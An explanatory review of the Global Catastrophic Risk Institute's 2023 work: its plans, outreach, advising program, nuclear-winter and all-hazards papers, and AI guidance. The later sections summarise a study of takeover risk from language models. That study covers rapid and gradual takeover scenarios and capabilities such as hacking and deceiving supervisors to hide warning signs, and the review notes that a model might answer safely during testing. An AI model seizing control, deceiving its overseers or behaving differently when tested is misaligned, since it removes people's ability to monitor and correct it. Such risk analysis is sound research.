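# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2023 Annual Report

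## GCRI and what it planned for 2023

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a very small American think tank that studies threats that could wreck civilization, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). In its 2023 Annual Report, executive director Seth Baum describes the institute's work that year and its plans for the next. The report must have come out around December 2023, because GCRI produces one at the end of every calendar year and Baum places two departures from the turn of 2022–23 "a year ago".

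Baum opens by calling 2023 a year of "learning and transition" and "a relatively quiet year" for GCRI. It was also the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, when politicians and newspapers that had paid little attention to catastrophic risk from AI began to discuss it. Baum then turns back to the previous year's report. Knowing what GCRI had planned helps in judging what it did in 2023.

Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's leading academic and professional society. According to GCRI, Baum trained in optics, then electrical engineering, then geography. Much of the institute's research applies the ordinary questions of risk analysis (how likely is an event, how bad would it be, what would change either) to events that have never happened. GCRI also tries to get the answers to people in government and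 industry who could use them.

It has always done this on a small scale. The core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022, all working remotely. GCRI has no charitable status of its own, so an established charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, receives donations on its behalf. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, lets American donors make tax-deductible gifts. Fiscally sponsored projects normally file no public tax returns of their own, so outsiders rely heavily on GCRI's annual reports for information about its finances.

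### Global catastrophic risk and the cross-risk approach

GCRI defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale. The number of deaths alone does not determine whether an event meets this definition. An earthquake that killed a million people in one country would not qualify, but a nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests on every continent would.

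The term is easily confused with "existential risk", which many writers use for threats to humanity's survival or its whole long-term future. Baum (2015) tried to clear up the confusion for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Baum explained that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is also what some people mean by existential risk.

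It is hard to know which catastrophes would be permanent. If civilization can recover from almost anything short of extinction, only the most extreme scenarios matter in the very long run. GCRI leans toward the view that civilization might fail to recover from lesser catastrophes, which would make many more events important. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists a review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The review praises the scholarship but faults Ord for focusing on only the most extreme scenarios and for trusting too much in civilization's resilience. Baum later reasoned similarly about climate change in a paper listed in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), arguing that the uncertainty about how bad warming could get is itself a reason to class it as a global catastrophic risk.

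GCRI takes a cross-risk approach, studying several risks together and how action on one raises or lowers another, while most people in the field pick one risk. Baum (2026) distinguishes connections between the risks from connections within the solutions. As an example of the first, suppose governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a nuclear war or pandemic then brought down the societies doing the spraying. The cooling would end, and the survivors would face rapid warming on top of the original disaster.

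Connections within solutions can help, as when one measure reduces several risks, or they can hurt. Asteroid deflection is the clearest case of harm. One way to turn an asteroid away from Earth is to set off a nuclear explosive near it. Preparing to do this would lower the risk of a collision, but it would also give governments a reason to keep nuclear explosives and could raise the risk of violent conflict. In a 2019 paper, Baum asked whether the reduction in collision risk outweighs the possible increase in conflict risk, a question that doesn't come up when asteroids are studied alone.

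The institute's most ambitious version of this idea was an "integrated assessment" of all the risks at once. *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the project as combining quantitative risk and decision analysis with qualitative reasoning to estimate the total risk and find out which parts of it deserve the most worry. An institute that studies all the risks has no obligation to spend every year on whichever one is in the news. Doing little work on AI for a year, which an organization devoted to AI would need to explain, could be a defensible choice for GCRI, provided that it spent the time on something of comparable value.

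### The year after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving the public easy access to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in "giant AI experiments". Elon Musk and many AI experts signed it. By the end of the year President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. *2023*, a round-up of the year's news on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AI "went mainstream", but adds that in May Americans still tended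 to think nuclear war, climate change or an asteroid was more likely than AI to cause human extinction.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that the group had in many ways spent years preparing for such a moment, and called the past year its most productive yet. GCRI had studied AI since 2011, but it entered 2023 focused largely on other events.

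### Why GCRI wanted to speak to the public

Baum finished the *2022 Annual Report* about two weeks or more after ChatGPT's release, since its list of talks includes a panel discussion on 12 December. The report doesn't mention ChatGPT or language models. GCRI came closest to mentioning them in its December 2022 newsletter, which lists "the release of new AI systems" among the year's important events, alongside the war in Ukraine, extreme weather and COVID-19.

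The war in Ukraine had done the most to change GCRI's direction. GCRI began 2022 with a set of research projects, but Russia invaded in late February, and the danger of nuclear war was suddenly in the news every day. In response, GCRI posted a series of analyses on social media and spoke with journalists, and Baum wrote an article for BBC Future on how to evaluate the risk of nuclear war. Extreme weather that summer put climate change in the headlines. In the autumn, the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on global catastrophic risk, so the collapse brought reporters to the field with different questions.

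Baum concluded from this that although the field had grown, very few people in it were engaging the public. GCRI saw a particular need for people who could put major events in perspective as they unfolded and propose constructive ways to reduce the risk. Baum argued that more people doing this could help motivate wider action.

The claim that GCRI should supply them needs its own argument. Baum argued that the institute's breadth suits events that touch several risks at once, and that it could explain ideas in plain terms and cope with the harassment that public figures face online. The breadth is well documented, but the other two strengths were more of a hope, which Baum worded tentatively ("we may also be able to"). GCRI had done this kind of work for one year, mostly on a single war. Commenting on the news also takes time away from research, which is a serious drawback when a handful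 of people do both.

GCRI had an older doubt about discussing AI in particular, which Baum described in its *2021 Annual Report* (2021). Talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, can help people understand the danger and act on it, but it can also prompt some groups, including governments, to try to build AGI without adequate safety standards. GCRI interviewed a range of knowledgeable people on the question, found it highly complex, and published nothing because it had not reached an answer. It expected to continue in 2022, but its report for that year gives no result. ChatGPT arguably made the worry much less relevant, since by 2023 hardly any government or technology company still needed to be told that advanced AI might be worth building.

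### The plans

The largest change Baum proposed for 2023 was to make outreach "a significantly larger portion of our portfolio". GCRI uses the term for its work with policymakers, the media and the public. Research had traditionally been GCRI's primary focus, but that "may change". Baum expected much of the outreach to take place in popular and social media and to stress practical solutions, some general and some specific to issues such as the war in Ukraine.

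GCRI was also doing policy work, taking part in two efforts to write guidance on AI: a standard from the engineering body IEEE on how organizations should govern AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Baum planned to continue with both and to take up other policy opportunities as they appeared.

GCRI planned to continue its existing research projects and to start new ones only selectively, favoring valuable work that it was uniquely qualified to do. The existing projects included several on AI that the donor Gordon Irlam had funded in late 2021. Fitzgerald's *December Newsletter* puts the gift at $200,000 and notes that Irlam had also supported GCRI's AI work in each of the three previous years. The gift was more than half of what GCRI was spending per year by the end of 2022, so AI had a secure place in the institute's research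 whatever happened to outreach.

AI's place in GCRI's work is hard to see from its publication lists. All nine of its 2021 publications were on AI. Baum again described the 2022 research as heavily focused on AI risk and related ethics, but none of that year's nine publications has AI as its main subject. They cover topics such as natural disasters, pandemic refuges, nuclear war, climate change and the ethics of space expansion. The closest to AI is a survey of the moral value of nonhuman things, including artificial ones. The most likely explanation is the delay between research and publication. For an institute of this size, one year's publications are therefore a poor guide to what its staff worked on that year, and the same caution applies to 2023.

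The last part of the plan concerned newcomers to the field. Every year since 2019, GCRI had run its Advising and Collaboration Program, an open call offering advice and introductions to anyone who wants to work on catastrophic risk. In 2022, GCRI received 73 inquiries, spoke with 54 of the people who inquired, and made 22 introductions, down from 96 inquiries, 81 conversations and 44 introductions in 2021. A smaller Fellowship Program honored people who had collaborated with GCRI. Baum promised to continue both programs in 2023, through new rounds "or in some other format", to help other organizations that bring people into the field, and to make more public statements on issues within it.

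### How far anyone can check them

Baum described these plans as "more open-ended" than those for the previous two years. At the end of 2021, he had reported that the year's work largely followed the published plan, and he cited this as a reason for confidence in the plan for 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine two months into 2022. After that, it was sensible to leave room for unexpected events, especially for an institute that wanted to comment on them.

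It is hard to hold GCRI to its plans for 2023 because they contain no number of articles or interviews, no deadlines and no target for the share of time spent on outreach. Baum wrote elsewhere in the same report that GCRI had made "no definitive decisions" about public engagement. Even the central promise, a larger share for outreach, is hard to check because GCRI does not publish how its staff divide their hours. That share could also rise without any more outreach if GCRI did less research. A fair check would compare both the amount of public work and its share of GCRI's total work with 2022.

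Other parts of the plan are easier to check, such as whether GCRI stayed involved with IEEE and NIST and whether it held another round of advising. The 2022 figures allow a rough comparison of size, which should make some allowance for lost staff. Baum's report announced only the departure of the ethicist Andrea Owe, but by January 2023 the deputy director, McKenna Fitzgerald, had also left, and only the two founders remained to carry out the plans.

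## What GCRI did in 2023, checked against the plan

GCRI published two papers in 2023, according to a short summary of its annual report on the website liveforever.club. One is about policies that address several catastrophic risks at once. The other is about nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if a nuclear war sent smoke from burning cities high into the atmosphere. Baum had warned that research might give way to outreach, so the short list of papers was not very surprising. But GCRI did little public outreach either, and its best figures for the year come from its advising program.

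### Policy for many risks at once

Emergency planners call preparations "all-hazards" when they serve more than one kind of disaster. A town needs ways to warn, move and feed people whether the emergency is a flood or a fire. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* extends this idea to events that could wreck civilization. Its author is probably Rumtin Sepasspour, who wrote about the same approach that November in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

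Sepasspour (2023) traces nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather (solar storms, for example) to common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. Weakening a shared driver would reduce all the risks it contributes to, but these drivers are hard to weaken. Few governments want less economic growth, and none can end geopolitical competition by itself.

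GCRI points out that some measures work against several risks, and that policymakers miss these measures when they consider one risk at a time. In an invented example, a grain reserve costs $10 billion and would prevent $4 billion of expected harm from each of three catastrophes. An office responsible for only one of them would reject the reserve because it would count only $4 billion in benefits, while an office responsible for all three would count $12 billion and buy it.

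The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) came to a similar view after a literature review, an expert survey and consultations. According to UNDRR's *Hazards with escalation potential*, hazards that can grow into global catastrophes tend to affect many systems at once and get past the usual emergency responses. Planning around those features should better prepare a government for a disaster that takes an unexpected form.

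The other 2023 paper, *Public health and nuclear winter* (Vilhelmsson and Baum, 2023), recommends stockpiling food, water, vaccines and other medicines to keep people alive until the climate recovers. It adds that these preparations could also help in other catastrophes, including climate change. The food would also be useful after a huge volcanic eruption, which can cool the climate abruptly. Vaccines would be useful in a nuclear winter as well as a pandemic, because a nuclear winter could spread cholera, typhus and other diseases.

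A food stockpile designed for a pandemic would not fully suit a nuclear winter, though. In a pandemic most farms can keep producing, and the difficulty is getting food to people who are ill or isolated. A nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years, so a reserve that was ample for a pandemic might run out early. A warehouse in a likely target city could also burn in a nuclear attack. A government that wanted one stockpile for both purposes would have to design it for nuclear war, the harder case, and pay more for it.

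The main objection to all-hazards policy is that a measure aimed at one risk may do more good for the same money. Suppose a general reserve would cut expected deaths from every catastrophe by 10 percent, while an equally expensive program would cut expected deaths from nuclear winter by 40 percent and do nothing about other risks. The program is better if nuclear winter accounts for more than a quarter of all expected deaths. GCRI can't settle the choice by pointing out that the risks are connected. It requires at least a rough idea of how large each risk is compared with the rest, which GCRI's integrated assessment was supposed to provide.

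The best reply is that all-hazards policy can supplement specialized work without replacing it. GCRI's complaint that policy "often" focuses on one risk at a time is about balance. Vilhelmsson and Baum accept that other public health research would help with nuclear winter, but say nuclear winter still needs "some dedicated attention".

The US government has tried to do both. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security later commissioned a Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment from RAND (2024). RAND looked for factors common to six risks and also discussed how to fit risk management to each hazard. This division of labor seems sensible, because an assessment of all the risks can show where they overlap and which ones officials have neglected, and specialists can then do the work that requires their expertise.

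### Nuclear winter as a public health problem

Andreas Vilhelmsson, who studies occupational and environmental medicine at Lund University in Sweden, had been a GCRI Fellow in 2022. His paper with Baum appeared in the *Journal of Public Health Policy* in June 2023. Baum had written about nuclear winter and food shortages since at least 2015, but bringing the subject to public health experts, who had mostly not addressed it, was new.

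Nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas would start large fires, and some of the smoke could rise into the stratosphere, above the clouds. No rain falls there to wash it out, so the smoke could spread around the world and block sunlight for several years. Strictly, "nuclear winter" means that summers become as cold as winters. Vilhelmsson and Baum use a broader definition that includes milder cooling, reduced rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

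Estimates of the human toll are very uncertain because nobody knows how large the war would be or how the survivors would respond. Climate scientists have modeled the cooling, and others have modeled its effect on crops, but much less research has examined what would happen to people. Vilhelmsson and Baum report that billions of lives may be at risk.

Health professionals have studied nuclear war since at least the 1980s, but they have concentrated on the explosions. They have commonly concluded that medical services could do very little for a city that had just been hit. Vilhelmsson and Baum argue that this conclusion doesn't apply well to nuclear winter, which many people could survive, especially if they had prepared. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and are unlikely targets, so their hospitals and health agencies might still be working. Yet the only mentions of nuclear winter on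 the website of the World Health Organization (WHO) were in documents from the 1980s.

For research, they propose adapting four existing methods:

- **Risk assessment:** Researchers could combine the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates illness and death from a comprehensive list of causes, with climate and crop models.
- **Epidemiological forecasting:** The methods that predict influenza outbreaks could help predict outbreaks after a nuclear war.
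- **Attribution science:** Researchers already estimate how much illness is due to global warming, and their models might be adapted to nuclear winter.
- **Geographic analysis:** Maps could combine likely targets, the movement of smoke and the location of farmland to show where people would suffer most.

Attribution looks like the weakest of these, because it normally starts with harm that has already happened and works out the cause, and nuclear winter has never happened. Attribution models of how cold, hunger and disease affect health may still be useful, but for forecasting. Geographic analysis is more promising because the differences between places are likely to be large. Vilhelmsson and Baum note that New Zealand, for instance, may fare relatively well.

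Vilhelmsson and Baum's policy agenda begins with stockpiles, but they stress that supplies are of little use if nobody can distribute them. Communities would need people able to run an emergency response while short of staff, materials and time. They cite as a precedent the emergency hospitals that Cold War planners set up in rural areas less likely to be hit. They want the WHO to produce a new guiding report on the subject and update it regularly. They also encourage health experts to join debates on arms control, but are cautious about the treaty banning nuclear weapons because its effects on states' security and on other disarmament efforts are uncertain.

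The paper makes a good case for some public health work on nuclear winter. Vilhelmsson and Baum put current public health spending on it at approximately zero, and a first study or a first WHO report would cost very little compared with the harm at stake. They explicitly leave open how much of a limited health budget should go to nuclear winter, so the argument is weaker for larger sums. A ministry deciding whether to stockpile grain would need the estimates that the research agenda is meant to produce.

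The paper also shows why an all-hazards approach might be useful. Nuclear winter doesn't fit neatly into defense, environmental or health policy, and Vilhelmsson and Baum blame this for its neglect. An office responsible for every catastrophe would at least have to consider nuclear winter, although the office could also end up with many risks to cover and no budget of its own.

The two papers fit reasonably well with the plan to continue existing research and be selective about new projects. The paper with Vilhelmsson came out of an existing collaboration, and the all-hazards report is on GCRI's core subject, the connections between risks.

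### Two local articles and two talks

There is less evidence that GCRI kept its promise to make outreach a much larger part of its work. Baum published two articles for general readers around the start of the year, both about the New York City area, where Baum lives. Baum argued in *City Limits*, a local news outlet, that New York's housing plans must address climate change as well as affordability. In *The Jersey Journal*, Baum opposed expanding a turnpike extension, saying it would harm the environment even if people drove electric vehicles. GCRI describes both as calls for changes in urban design that would cut greenhouse gas emissions and bring other benefits.

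The dates of the two articles make it less likely that they were the start of something larger. *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) dates the housing article to 29 December 2022 and the turnpike article to 9 January 2023. So only one appeared in 2023, and Baum may well have begun both before finishing the plan for the year. The next popular article on the list is from April 2025, more than two years later.

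The articles do match one part of the plan, which was to stress practical solutions. A single article on local planning also has some chance of being noticed by the people making the decision. But the articles don't put major world events in perspective, which was the main aim of the planned outreach, and opposing a road expansion in New Jersey requires little of GCRI's knowledge of many risks. The war in Ukraine continued throughout 2023 and AI was constantly in the news, but Baum's list has no popular article from that year on either.

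Inexperience doesn't explain the gap, since Baum used to comment on world events often. Baum lists 14 popular pieces from 2015 alone, many of them in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, on subjects from nuclear deterrence to killer robots. The 2022 plan amounted to a return to this kind of commentary.

GCRI also gave fewer talks. Its *Speaking Engagements* lists two for 2023, both by Baum and both online. In February he spoke to Yale Effective Altruism, a student group, about strategy and careers in preventing global catastrophe. In May he gave an introduction to the subject at a symposium hosted by Scholars for Society. Owe and Fitzgerald gave five of the 13 talks listed for 2022, so their departures account for less than half of the drop, and Baum's own talks fell from eight to two.

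GCRI's contact with policymakers is harder to judge. According to the summary on liveforever.club, GCRI engaged with them, and its work on AI guidance was still under way when the year began. The only 2023 item among GCRI's policy posts is the all-hazards report.

On this evidence, the turn to public commentary did not happen in 2023. Some commentary may be missing from the lists, since social media posts and conversations with journalists rarely appear on a CV. But Baum's account of the year also suggests a pause. GCRI says it used its "newly streamlined situation" to reinvest in itself and reconsider the direction of its activities. That can be a good use of a year, but it isn't what the plan described.

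### Statements, Fellows and advising

GCRI kept its promises to the rest of the field much more fully. It published two of the promised public statements in January 2023. In one, it responded to comments by Nick Bostrom, a well-known researcher on catastrophic risk, about race and intelligence. GCRI called the idea of a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence "very harmful and scientifically dubious". It also repeated a point from a 2020 statement of its own, that racism matters in its own right and has significant implications for global catastrophic risk.

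The other statement was about GCRI itself. After Fitzgerald and Owe left, the team consisted entirely of white men from very similar backgrounds, and GCRI wrote that it was "not happy about it". It argued that a more varied team would benefit from different perspectives, but the team still had the same two members at the end of the year.

GCRI had more room to act on the concern in its programs for people outside the team. It put diversity and inclusion first among the five themes of its 2023 advising call. Two of the year's three Fellows worked at new catastrophic risk organizations, one in Africa and the other in the Spanish-speaking world. The third was collaborating with GCRI on the psychology of AI governance. The fellowship mainly recognizes people who already work with GCRI, but it can be part of a longer relationship. According to GCRI, two of the four Fellows in 2022 had come through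 the advising program. Vilhelmsson's fellowship that year preceded one of the two papers of 2023.

The advising program ran from mid-August to 10 October, and joining required only a short email. GCRI (2023) reports that 44 people answered the open call and six more got in touch separately. GCRI spoke with 43 of these 50 people, in 44 individual calls and three group calls. About half the participants wanted careers in AI governance. Others were interested in subjects such as biosecurity, the law, recovery after a catastrophe, and extremists who might try to cause one. People responded from 15 countries, down from 26 the year before, and about half lived in the United States or Britain.

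GCRI made 54 introductions in 2023, up from 22 in 2022, although it spoke with fewer people. Part of the increase may come from how GCRI counted. The 2023 figure includes introductions between participants as well as to people in GCRI's networks, while the 2022 report refers only to "professional network introductions". GCRI also spoke with 86 percent of those who came forward, up from 74 percent, even though two people ran the program instead of the previous four.

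### 2022, 2023 and 2024 compared

The 2022 annual report lists nine publications, but four are magazine or forum articles. The two papers from 2023 should therefore be compared with the other five, which include a book chapter and a book review. For 2024, GCRI lists five papers and reports. The table counts talks and popular articles by the calendar year in which they appeared.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
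|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly papers and reports | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Popular articles by Baum | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Talks | 13 | 2 | none listed |
| People who asked for advice | 73 | 50 | not given |
| People GCRI spoke with | 54 | 43 | 23 |
| Introductions | 22 | 54 | 16 |
| Fellows | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The number of popular articles and talks fell sharply and kept falling in 2024. The advising program shrank more slowly at first, then lost almost half of its remaining participants. Only the number of papers recovered, and that count is also the most sensitive to how one assigns dates.

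Journals often put a paper online months before they place it in a numbered issue. GCRI counted its papers on pandemic refuges and natural catastrophes in 2022, but Baum gives both of them 2023 issue dates. Counting them in 2023 would lower the 2022 total from five to three and raise the 2023 total from two to four, and 2023 would no longer look quiet for research. Some of the work behind the 2024 papers probably also took place in 2023. One of them reports a survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19, and such a survey can take many months to design, run and analyze.

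The counts also give equal weight to very different things. A book review and a survey of 168 scientists each count as one publication, and an introduction counts the same whether it leads to a career or gets no reply. GCRI doesn't report what became of the people it advised. Whether the WHO writes the report that Vilhelmsson and Baum asked for would be a better measure of the nuclear winter paper's success than its appearance on a list.

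## GCRI's work on AI risk after ChatGPT

GCRI's two remaining staff did more on AI than the 2023 Annual Report suggests. Neither of the year's two papers is about AI, and the summary by Live Forever Club doesn't mention the subject, whether under research, outreach or the plans for 2024. Some of the staff's AI work was on guidance for companies, some took place at the University of California, Berkeley, and the most substantial paper came out in 2024.

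### Guidance for companies

The IEEE guidance that GCRI had promised to keep working on is P2863, *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The "P" marks a project that is still a draft. A recommended practice describes what organizations should do, unlike a full IEEE standard, which sets requirements they must meet to claim compliance. P2863 covers how organizations that develop or use AI should run themselves, including who is accountable, how to train staff, how to audit performance, and how to handle safety, transparency and bias.

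Baum and Owe both sat on the expert working group. According to GCRI, they wanted the document to deal properly with catastrophic risks, environmental issues and nonhumans. If they succeeded, even a company that adopted the guidance for ordinary commercial reasons would have to consider catastrophic risk. But adoption is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily tell what one or two members changed in a text written by a committee. Owe's departure left Baum as GCRI's only member of the group.

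NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, the month GCRI's team shrank to two. The framework is voluntary and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. GCRI had supported an effort by several organizations to make the framework address catastrophic risk. Barrett led that effort, but GCRI specified that he did so as a fellow of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and as an analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit.

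NIST's framework has to suit everything from loan scoring to chatbots, so it omits a lot of detail about any one kind of system. Other organizations can add that detail by writing a "profile", which adapts the framework to a particular use or technology. The Berkeley center published one in November 2023 for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT-4 that can do many tasks. Barrett was the lead author, and more than 100 people gave input.

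Under the profile, developers should decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and identify foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They should consider whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, have testers attack it before release, and then explicitly decide whether to go ahead. After release, they should keep tracking the risks they have found.

The profile also puts much of the responsibility on the company that builds the underlying model. A small firm that sells a medical chatbot based on someone else's model can test the chatbot, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The profile therefore assigns each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it. The center released version 1.1 in January 2025.

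GCRI deserves only modest credit for the profile. It supported the earlier NIST effort, and Barrett had worked on AI catastrophe with Baum for years, including on a 2017 risk analysis. But Barrett wrote the profile in his Berkeley roles, with colleagues there, and GCRI did not count it among its two papers for 2023. The profile mainly shows how limited GCRI's capacity was, since one of its two staff members was doing what may have been his most influential work of the year for another institution.

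### AI in the advising program

Two of the five themes in GCRI's *Open call for advisees and collaborators August 2023* (2023) were about AI. GCRI wrote that recent advances had opened up opportunities in AI governance, but that newcomers still had a lot to learn before they could contribute. It invited people with backgrounds in either governance or computer science.

The other theme, "AI politics", is less common in a careers program. By mid-2023 people were arguing about whether AI posed a catastrophic risk and whether anyone should discuss the possibility. GCRI wrote of "intense opposition" to work on catastrophic AI risk and offered to help people facing it. It pointed them to an older GCRI paper on reconciling those who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about its long-term dangers.

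None of GCRI's five publications for 2024 is on the psychology of AI governance, the subject of one 2023 Fellow's project.

### Could a language model take over the world?

GCRI's main response to ChatGPT was *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), a paper in *Risk Analysis* on whether an LLM could seize control of the world and cause a catastrophe. The final version is from July 2024, but it draws heavily on news and research from 2023, so Baum probably did a good part of the work that year, which was a quiet one for GCRI.

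People had worried about AI takeover by hypothetical machines since at least 1965, and after ChatGPT some began to worry about actual products. The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought anything more advanced than GPT-4 would be unacceptably dangerous. Critics replied that this talk distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased text and the exploitation of low-paid workers.

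Baum thought a careful analysis would be useful to both sides. If the risk turned out to be low, the critics would have a firmer basis for turning to other problems, and if it was high, policy would have to change. The analysis would still be useful even if experts agreed that the risk was tiny, because they might be wrong and the harm would be extreme.

A takeover catastrophe, as Baum defines it, has two parts. AI systems gain control of the world, so that humans can no longer shut them down or determine their own fate, and the systems then use that control in a way that does enormous harm. Baum concentrates on the first part, and describes two ways it could happen:

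- **Rapid takeover by one system:** An LLM's training gives it the goal of picking the right next piece of text. An advanced one might seize the world's resources to do this better, and kill everyone as a side effect.
- **Gradual takeover by many systems:** Companies hand more and more of the economy to LLMs, with good results at first. Eventually people can't remove the automation without great suffering, then they lose oversight of it, and finally it squeezes them out of the resources they need to live.

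Baum then compared what LLMs could do with seven characteristics, taken from earlier research, that AI systems may need for a takeover. The ratings below follow GCRI's summary of the paper.

| Characteristic | What it means | LLMs of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own abilities, for example by changing its code | Particularly far short |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Particularly far short |
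| Social manipulation | Getting people and institutions to help, knowingly or not | Significant limitations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws despite opposition | Particularly far short |
| Technology research | Inventing technologies that could thwart humans | Particularly far short |
| Economic productivity | Earning resources, or making human workers unnecessary | Significant limitations |
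| Dangerous goals | Having aims that would lead to a catastrophic takeover | Not a capability |

The models showed some ability in all of the first six, but the gaps between what they could do and what a takeover might require appeared large, so Baum concluded that current LLMs fell "well short".

The seven characteristics fit together in a simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe. The first term is the chance that a system's six capabilities would let it take over, and the second is the chance that its goals would lead it to do so catastrophically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first is 1 in 100 and the second is 1 in 5, which makes the risk 1 in 500. If better capabilities raise the first term to 1 in 2, the risk becomes 1 in 10, even though the system's goals are no worse. Baum put no numbers into the formula because too little is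 known about takeover to justify them.

Baum was less sure about future models. Larger LLMs had shown abilities that surprised people, which made it hard to say what even larger ones could not do. But developers might run short of training data, computing power or money, and some experts thought that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, had basic limits that larger models would not overcome. GCRI thought the most plausible danger was a system that combined an LLM with other kinds of AI. Researchers had already built a combined system to play the strategy game Diplomacy, using planning algorithms to make up for the LLM's weakness at strategy.

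The policy advice based on this verdict is that extreme measures might not be warranted yet, but governments and companies should watch for signs that LLMs or other AI systems are acquiring the seven characteristics, and be ready to act more aggressively if they are.

### Objections to the method

Baum concedes that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. This caveat matters more for the gradual scenario, in which people voluntarily give the systems control because it is profitable. That scenario depends mainly on economic productivity, one of the two capabilities in which LLMs were less far behind. An LLM that conquers the world by itself would probably also need to be good at strategy and hacking. The paper therefore gives less reason to rule out a slow takeover than a sudden one.

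Monitoring is also difficult because, as Baum notes, developers don't disclose everything about their models, and even the designers don't fully understand how the models work. Monitors could miss a capability that appears suddenly, or learn of it only after a company has deployed the model. One of the seven characteristics, social manipulation, includes deceiving the people who supervise the system. A model that was good at this might be able to hide the other warning signs.

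Baum's default is to hold off on drastic action until warning signs emerge. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be irreversible might instead want developers to show that a model is safe before they build it. In the climate paper from the same year, Baum treated uncertainty as a reason to take a risk more seriously. The two papers don't contradict each other, since calling something a catastrophic risk is different from saying that it justifies drastic action, but a reader could fairly ask why uncertainty matters less for AI. The likely answer is that stopping AI development would have major downsides, and the models Baum examined seemed far from being able to take over.

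### The verdict in 2026

That last point no longer holds. Leading models can now carry out long computing tasks on their own, find and exploit software flaws, and do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. These abilities are directly relevant to strategizing, hacking, technology research and intelligence amplification, the four characteristics on which Baum found LLMs furthest behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". The models' performance supports his claim, though he has a commercial interest in making it. Baum thought it plausible that developers would play up the danger to make their products look advanced, but noted that corporations have more often downplayed risks.

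The idea that deep learning might be too limited also looks less plausible now, since today's models still rely on it. Baum's guess about combined systems looks more accurate, because much of current models' power comes from connecting them to other software, which lets them run programs and check their own results.

None of this shows that a model could take over the world. Being superhuman at many tasks is different from defeating organized human opposition, and nobody knows how much of each capability a takeover would require. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. But Baum's conclusion rested on large gaps in capability, and it would be unsafe to assume those gaps remain. By the paper's rule, this is a reason for stronger governance.

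It also makes the last characteristic, dangerous goals, much more important. While the first term in Baum's formula was tiny, the second hardly mattered. Goals are also the hardest of the seven characteristics to measure. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests that includes seven categories of catastrophic and existential risk, measured how often each of 22 LLMs gave an unsafe response. Most models had consistently high rates in two of these categories, one covering loss of control and power seeking and the other loss of human agency.

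These results are worrying but only weak evidence about the models' goals. A model can write a plan for seizing power in response to a prompt without having any lasting goal of its own. A model with dangerous goals could also give safe answers during testing. Baum had argued in 2024 that studying how LLMs respond to queries gives limited insight into their internal goals.

### Who decides what an AI system values?

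The other AI paper that GCRI lists from 2024, by Baum in the journal *AI and Ethics*, is about one weakness of social choice ethics. Under this approach, which some researchers propose, an AI system should follow the combined values of society, much as an elected government is supposed to follow its voters. The weakness is that people can manipulate the result.

GCRI uses elections as an example, citing voter suppression, disinformation, sham elections and even genocide. It illustrates the point with a ballot from Nazi Germany's 1938 referendum on annexing Austria, on which the circle for "Yes" was much larger than the one for "No".

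Suppose nine people live in a village, and an AI system manages their forest according to what the majority wants. Five want to keep the forest and four want to cut it down. Someone who wants the timber could persuade the system's designers that two of the five don't count as residents, which makes the vote four to three for cutting. Or they could convince one of the five that the trees are diseased, which makes it five to four for cutting. In both cases the system counts correctly and does what its designers asked, so a check on whether it obeys the majority would find nothing wrong.

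Voters can sometimes undo a rigged election at the next one. If a powerful AI system took its values from a single rigged count of people's values, there might be no later chance to correct the result. Designers would therefore need to decide whose values to include, and protect the count from rigging, before giving the system much power.

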